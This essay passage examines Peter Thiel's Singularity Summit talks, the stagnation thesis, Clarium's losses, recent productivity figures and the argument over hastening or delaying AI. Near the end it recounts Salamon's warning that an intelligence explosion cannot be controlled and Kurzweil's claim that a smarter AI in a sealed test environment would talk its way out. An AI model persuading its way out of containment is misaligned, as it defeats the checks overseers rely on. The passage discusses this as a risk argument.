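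The economist Donald Marron replied to Kahn in *House Prices and Productivity* (2009) that fundamentals had played a part, but that bubble forces, built on credit excesses and human error, were particularly important. Reason's *Fed Study Vindicates Fed* called Kahn's conclusion "interesting but tortured" and pointed out that his explanation rests more on mistaken statistics about productivity than on productivity itself.

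Kahn's account is also hard to reconcile with stagnation since 1973. Lenders who had seen slow growth for a generation should have come to expect it, and slow growth that is expected does not lead to broken promises. For Thiel's argument to work, something must have raised hopes again. He filled this gap in a later interview, quoted in Econlib (2011), where he said that people had expected the country to be much wealthier in 2010 than it was in 1995. This version is close to Kahn's and stronger than the one in the Summit reports. One of Econlib's readers suggested that easy credit might instead have created the optimism about technology, because venture capital funds had to put their money somewhere.

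### Needing growth and getting it

Schulman's main objection was that a society does not get growth just because it has already promised the proceeds. He compared Thiel's argument to a poker player claiming that his pair of threes should beat a flush because he has already set aside the winnings for next month's rent. This is a good reply to anyone who expects growth because it is needed, but Thiel thought that growth might well not happen and was arguing that people should worry about this more.

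Schulman then asked what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel answered that there might be another collapse like the one of the previous two years. When asked whether growth had no limits, he said that people would have to deal with further setbacks when they came. Schulman wrote afterwards that he should have asked why speeding up innovation was so important if a collapse was coming sooner or later.

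One could answer that a later collapse is better than an earlier one, especially if people are richer when it comes. But each round of growth may also encourage people to make larger promises, and Thiel's argument includes no way to prevent this. A country could instead promise less, let inflation reduce its debts, or make pensions depend on what it can afford, all of which would be painful but wouldn't require a singularity.

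Thiel's argument that a broken promise is as dangerous as a nuclear war depends on a further claim. According to IEET's brief report, he said that capitalism in crisis would turn into totalitarianism, not freedom. This is the least supported step in the argument. Germany became totalitarian during the depression of the 1930s, but the United States and Britain remained democracies, and no country in Western Europe became totalitarian after 2008.

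Other questions were about who would develop the new technology and who would benefit. Thiel said that the government paid far too little attention to science and technology, but also that it had no role in innovation. An audience member raised the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's worry that enhanced humans would become a separate class. Thiel called this implausible, saying that technology spreads to everyone in time, as mobile phones had. According to IEET, when asked about poor people going without new technologies, he said he was more concerned that the technologies would not arrive at all.

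### The bubble forecast and Clarium's losses

In reply to the first question, Thiel predicted no more bubbles for twenty years. He thought the economy would either boom continuously or stay depressed, because people had become too aware of bubbles for the old cycle to continue.

Thiel seems to have changed his mind within about three months. Khan's *Peter Thiel thinks we're in irrational exuberance, crazy edition* compares the forecast with an interview in the January 2010 issue of Wired, in which Thiel said that markets were back in "a zone of irrational exuberance". He thought it might be even less rational than 1999, because this time investors had no story about the future.

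The twenty years run until October 2029, and the forecast has not done well so far. The US economy grew moderately for a decade, went through a short recession in the 2020 pandemic and recovered, so it neither boomed continuously nor stayed depressed. Bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value between November 2021 and November 2022, which looks like the end of a bubble, although it later reached new highs. Thiel did not define a bubble, so a defender of the forecast could deny that any particular boom was one.

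His hedge fund, Clarium Capital, did badly in the same period. It lost 4.5 percent in 2008, 25 percent in 2009 and 23 percent in 2010, according to Forbes (Caulfield and Perlroth, 2011). Investors who had stayed since the middle of 2008 were down 65 percent. These figures imply that the fund gained more than 50 percent in the first half of 2008 and lost it all by December. Clarium had followed the oil price up to $147 a barrel and down to $34. Its assets fell from a peak of $6 billion to $460 million, more than trading losses alone can explain, so clients must also have withdrawn a great deal of money.

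Caulfield and Perlroth thought that Thiel's forecasts were right but his timing was badly off. An Econlib reader went further, asking whether the losses should lower confidence in his view of the economy. The losses are weak evidence about technology, since the fund bet mainly on oil, currencies and bonds, but they do count against the idea that he could use his theory to predict what markets would do next. Over the same years, his $500,000 investment in Facebook grew into a stake worth $1.5 billion.

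### Productivity since the talk

If Thiel was right that technology drives growth in rich countries, productivity figures should eventually show whether the shortfall has ended. US productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019, which fits his pessimism. It has grown faster since then, and in March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The latest figure is a rise of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If output per hour grew at that rate for 30 years and people worked the same hours, the promises in the example above would take about 39 percent of income, which is much less than 54 percent but still more than people had planned for.

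Some recent headlines sound more dramatic. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth for a single quarter, converted to a yearly rate, and such figures fluctuate. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 was first 4.9 percent and later 5.2. The government first estimated 2.8 percent for the following quarter, but the official text in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives 1.8. The 2007 revision in Kahn's paper shows that even a trend lasting several years can disappear when better data arrive.

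The totals also don't show how much of the improvement is due to AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (January 2026) reports that the rise came as businesses invested heavily in AI. But spending on data centres can raise output before AI makes anyone else's work more efficient. Productivity also rises when firms produce the same amount with fewer hours of work, and Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describes an economy with little hiring. Manufacturing productivity rose at a yearly rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. To separate the effect of AI from these other causes, economists would need to compare firms or industries that use it heavily with similar ones that do not.

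## The 2011 talk, and how Thiel's view sat beside the institute's

In 2009 Thiel described what happens when technology falls short. In his last Summit talk, "Back to the future", given in New York in October 2011, he discussed why it had fallen short and who could change that. According to The Street's *Society Turned Against Tech, Thiel Says* (2011), he told the audience that society had turned against technology and become uncomfortable imagining the far future.

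Thiel built the talk on a distinction between globalization and technology, much like the one he had drawn in 2008 between extensive and intensive growth. Globalization copies what already works elsewhere, while technology adds something new. He thought globalization was moving fast and technology was not. In Fortune's *Peter Thiel's The Challenge of the Future* (2014), an extract from his book *Zero to One*, he called globalization horizontal progress and technology vertical progress, and said horizontal progress is easy to imagine because people already know what it looks like.

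Thiel said people saw China becoming more like the United States, but that this could not last without major innovation. If poorer countries simply copied the American way of life, he argued, scarce resources would lead to global conflict. In 2011, for example, Americans were about 4.5 percent of the world's population and used about a fifth of its oil. If everyone had used as much per person, world consumption would have been more than four times as high. But Western Europeans lived about as well on roughly half as much oil per person, using existing technology, and poorer countries could copy that lower consumption too.

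Thiel also disliked the phrase "developed world", because it implies that nothing more needs to happen in rich countries.

His evidence about the culture was lighter. When someone asked about Apple's popularity, he answered that its products suit a society that distrusts technology, because they hide the technology. Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* quotes him as saying that using an iPad or iPhone is "almost like magic". He also contrasted Spock, who wanted to be less human in the original *Star Trek* series of the 1960s, with the android Data, who wanted to be more human in the later series.

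This is weak evidence. Makers of mature products usually hide the machinery, and few drivers want to look at the engine. Frightening machines were also popular in fiction before the slowdown. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts, came out in 1968. Thiel thinks the story of progress still seemed intact that year, according to a collection of his statements by Ngo and Nixon. If the public did lose interest in the future, slow progress may have been the cause rather than the result.

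Thiel told the audience that the necessary innovation would come from people like them, who took the future seriously. He advised them to start a company only to solve a hard problem. One test was whether the twentieth employee would have a good reason to join. The first few get credit as founders and the hundredth joins a working business, but the twentieth needs a compelling story. His example was SpaceX, which he said had attracted brilliant engineers because no other group was trying to reach Mars.

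On this point Thiel differed from Kurzweil more than from the institute. In a talk from about 2019, which Ngo and Nixon also quote, he mocked Kurzweil's picture of the singularity as one in which people "sit back and eat some popcorn" while the movie of the future plays. He thought this picture and Hollywood's stories about killer robots were both based on the mistaken assumption that technology is accelerating.

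### "The End of the Future"

Thiel set out the evidence for a slowdown, field by field, in "The End of the Future", an essay that National Review published on 3 October 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*. In transport, he wrote, travel had grown faster for centuries until the supersonic airliner Concorde retired in 2003. In medicine, Congress had promised in 1970 to defeat cancer within six years. By his figures, the life expectancy of American men rose by 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990, but by only 3.8 in the next twenty.

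Thiel wrote that grain yields rose by 126 percent from 1950 to 1980 but by only 47 percent afterwards. Annual growth thus fell from about 2.8 percent to about 1.2 percent. These percentages exaggerate the change because the later gains started from a much higher base. A field that produced 100 units of grain in 1950 would have produced 226 in 1980 and about 332 in 2011, a gain of 126 units in the first period and about 106 in the second. Whether farming had stagnated depends on whether one expects yields to grow by a steady percentage or by a steady amount.

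Thiel considered energy the most important case, and thought that failure there had roughly cancelled out the progress in computers. Oil cost more in 2011, after inflation, than in the crisis of 1979–80. He called "clean tech" a euphemism for unaffordable energy, and warned that without dramatic breakthroughs the alternative to oil might be coal. He cited Warren Buffett's $44 billion investment in a railway company as a sign of this, since coal made up 40 percent of rail freight.

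Over the next ten years the price of solar panels fell by roughly four fifths, American coal use fell by more than half, and in 2020 the United States became a net exporter of petroleum. If Thiel were to count shale drilling and cheap solar panels as the breakthroughs he had asked for, then he called energy technology a failure just before it improved quickly, which makes it hard to trust the same method when he applies it to other fields.

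### Tyler Cowen and the Great Stagnation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, spoke at the same Summit on "The Great Stagnation", the title of a short book he had published that year. He also debated the subject with the institute's Michael Vassar. MIRI's archive has a recording of Cowen's talk but not of the debate.

ITIF's *Debate on "The Great Stagnation"* (2011), a notice from a Washington think tank, reports Cowen's argument that the typical American household's income had grown slowly since the 1970s because innovation no longer drove the economy as it once had, and that the internet had not changed this. When a reader on Econlib wrote that Thiel had been saying this before Cowen, Cowen replied that he had credited Thiel in the book and dedicated it to him. Another reader pointed out that Michael Mandel had suggested the idea in 2009.

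Cowen used milder figures than Thiel, who described wages as flat since 1973. Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* reports on another conference in 2011, where Cowen said that median income had risen by about 25 percent since 1973, or 0.6 percent a year. He also said that the country was producing new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s.

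The two men also differed over the cause. Cowen's book mainly attributes the slowdown to the exhaustion of "low-hanging fruit", easy gains that a country can make only once, such as settling free land or sending most children to school. Thiel put more weight on regulation and attitudes. If Cowen is right, a roomful of determined people can do less than Thiel hoped, because the remaining problems are harder. But Cowen did not think the slowdown was permanent. According to Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021), the general view at a 2021 panel that included him was that it was ending.

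### Why Thiel funded the institute

By October 2009 Thiel had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which the institute last updated in April 2026, now lists a total of $1,627,000, all under the Thiel Foundation's name. The foundation is the fifth-largest donor on the list, just behind Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn and far behind the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which gave $15.9 million. It is listed as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

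Thiel cared at least as much about ageing. In 2006 he pledged a matching grant of $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for anti-ageing research, more than twice what he ever gave the institute. He told the 2011 audience that when the press reported his support for Aubrey de Grey's work on ageing, his parents worried that it was embarrassing.

Thiel told Reason in 2007 that he preferred long-term causes that no company would fund. Governments and universities would not fund them either, he said, because the causes were too unconventional or did not fit a political agenda. For AI especially, he added, another reason was that people can easily imagine the climate changing, and perhaps become hysterical about it, but when it comes to computers running the world "there's just no imagination at all".

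### The accelerator and the bomb

In the same interview, Reason asked about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they are too dangerous. Thiel called this "not even wrong". He said that if virtuous people gave up the technologies, evil people would develop them. Only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone, and it would be arrogant to think that stopping research in the United States would stop it in the Chinese military or among terrorists. He feared that regulation and cultural attitudes were holding back free countries, where people were likely to develop the technologies in a more benign way. He thought the best course was to "just hit the accelerator really hard".

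Thiel left out the possibility of partial limits. Countries restrict nuclear and biological weapons by treaty, without a world government. These treaties sometimes fail, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing one, so his worry about cheating is reasonable. That is a reason to doubt a ban, but it doesn't follow that everyone should go faster. Thiel himself said elsewhere in the interview that people have to choose which technologies to foster and which to be more careful about.

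Thiel also assumes that how the technology turns out depends on the character of the people who build it. Anna Salamon, a fellow at the institute, had rejected this for smarter-than-human AI. According to Reason, she told the 2009 Summit that nobody can control an intelligence explosion once it starts, and compared trying to do so to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. An AI might get rid of people simply because their matter could be rearranged to serve its goals better. She called a friendly AI the "hardest goal humans have ever tried". On this view, well-meaning engineers in a free country would be no safer than the Chinese military unless they had solved that problem first.

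The philosopher David Chalmers suggested at the same Summit that engineers might let an AI develop inside a sealed computing environment and release it only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to check, and that a much smarter AI would notice them and talk its way out. If Kurzweil was right, testing could not replace getting the design right at the start.

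Even so, Thiel and the institute both thought that the outcome depended on what people did, and that very few people were doing anything. The New Atlantis (2009) describes a panel at which Thiel said that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky, sitting next to him, said that it had never occurred to him not to. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which a donor who wanted faster technology could support without contradicting himself.

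Thiel worried most that the singularity would come too late, while Salamon worried most that it would begin before anyone knew how to make it safe.

### What a delay costs

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) supports Salamon's side. Bostrom argued that slow technological progress is an enormous loss, because so many future lives are never lived, but that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long delay.

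For example, suppose that humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and that if it survives, it will flourish for a billion years. A delay uses up some of those years. A delay that raises the chance of survival to 51 percent is worth accepting if it lasts less than about 20 million years. But if only the next hundred years matter, the same improvement is worth a delay of less than two years.

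So the result assumes that the future will be very long and that the people in it count as much as those alive today. Someone who cares mainly about present people will be less patient, since many of them would die during even a 50-year delay. Thiel seems to have felt this impatience. He told Reason that he expected to live to between 100 and 120, and was frustrated that technology was not moving faster.

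The result also assumes that waiting is safe, which Thiel denied. He thought that a world without growth would drift towards conflict or tyranny. If a ten-year delay raised the chance that AI goes well from 50 to 55 percent, but each year of waiting carried its own risk of a permanent disaster, that risk could outweigh the gain.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Chance of a good outcome after a ten-year delay | Better than the 50% without a delay? |
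|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 54.5% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 52.3% | Yes |
| 1% | 49.7% | No |
| 2% | 44.9% | No |

The delay stops being worthwhile when the yearly risk of a disaster from which humanity never recovers reaches about 0.95 percent, which is high for that kind of disaster. A depression or an ordinary war would not count, and most tyrannies have ended. Thiel's fears about stagnation therefore support hurrying only if a large share of the troubles he described would be permanent, or if delay does little to make AI safer.

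In "Existential Risk and Growth", Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make a better case for speed. They argue that faster growth can lower the total risk even if it raises the risk for a while. One reason is that humanity may have to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, and faster growth would shorten it. If the risk is 1 percent a year, a 50-year stage carries a total risk of about 39 percent, and a 25-year stage about 22 percent. The other reason is that richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend more on safety.

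This argument depends on there being a safer stage to reach and on governments spending the money. It also works best when the danger comes from living with a technology, as with nuclear weapons, rather than from creating it. The danger in Salamon's intelligence explosion comes from creating the technology. People face it once, however quickly they get there, and a hurried start may make it worse.

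One calculation can include both dangers. Suppose the dangerous stage ends with the launch of a self-improving AI, and the launch has a 20 percent chance of ending in ruin if people take 50 years to prepare. They survive both the stage and the launch with a probability of about 48 percent. If they reach the launch in 25 years instead, their overall odds improve unless the rush raises the risk of the launch above about 38 percent. Thiel's view holds only if preparation matters little or the other dangers are large, whereas the institute thought the outcome depended almost entirely on preparation.

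### Where the two sides went

Thiel kept his priorities for years. In March 2015 he gave a talk at Harvard with the same title as his last Summit talk. The abstract, on the *Back to the Future* (2015) page of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, lists the question of whether AI will replace humanity among the "very long term nightmares" that distract people from the next twenty years. It suggests that the most important question for that period might be whether society will create enough new technology to sustain itself.

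By February 2024 Thiel was giving the danger more weight. In *Political Theology* (2024), a Conversations with Tyler interview with Cowen, he said that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously". But he wanted to add a one-world totalitarian government to the usual list of existential risks, and found it at least as scary as the others. In biblical terms, he said, people are supposed to worry about Armageddon, but perhaps they should worry more about the Antichrist, who comes first. This is close to the "narrow path" of his 2008 essay and to his reply to Joy.

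He also made fun of the "rationalists" of San Francisco's East Bay, a movement that grew largely around Yudkowsky's writing. He compared them to Calvinists, who in his view think people are too depraved to reason. He said rationalists claim to be rational but inwardly believe that nobody can ever be right, only "a little bit less wrong". The phrase is a play on LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded.

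In June 2025 Thiel gave a long interview to Ross Douthat of the New York Times. The Nation (2025) reported that he still believed the West had been stagnating since the 1970s and would keep stagnating without a radical shake-up. He told Douthat that the default political answer to existential risks was "one-world governance". In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale takes this remark as a strong clue to why Thiel gave a series of lectures on the Antichrist. On that reading, Thiel feared both an AI disaster and what people might do to prevent one.

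The institute's description of its work also no longer commits it to building a smarter-than-human AI system. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* gives its purpose as ensuring that such systems "have a positive impact".

In *I've been allergic to AI for a long time* (The Spectator, December 2025), Thiel traced the slowdown to a delayed reaction to nuclear weapons. He thought that from the 1970s people had tried to regulate and slow science because they feared where it was going. The result would be a "really lame world where nothing happens", though one that might be harder to blow up. He admitted this was a real trade-off, but said his instinct was to push back.

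His complaints about AI itself in that interview were economic. He thought that a few big companies might capture most of the returns, and that AI would probably replace workers more than it helped them. He did not expect it to produce enough growth to solve the American budget deficit. This was a more modest forecast than the one he gave at the 2007 Summit, where he said the singularity could bring the biggest boom ever. But he said that if society had no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".
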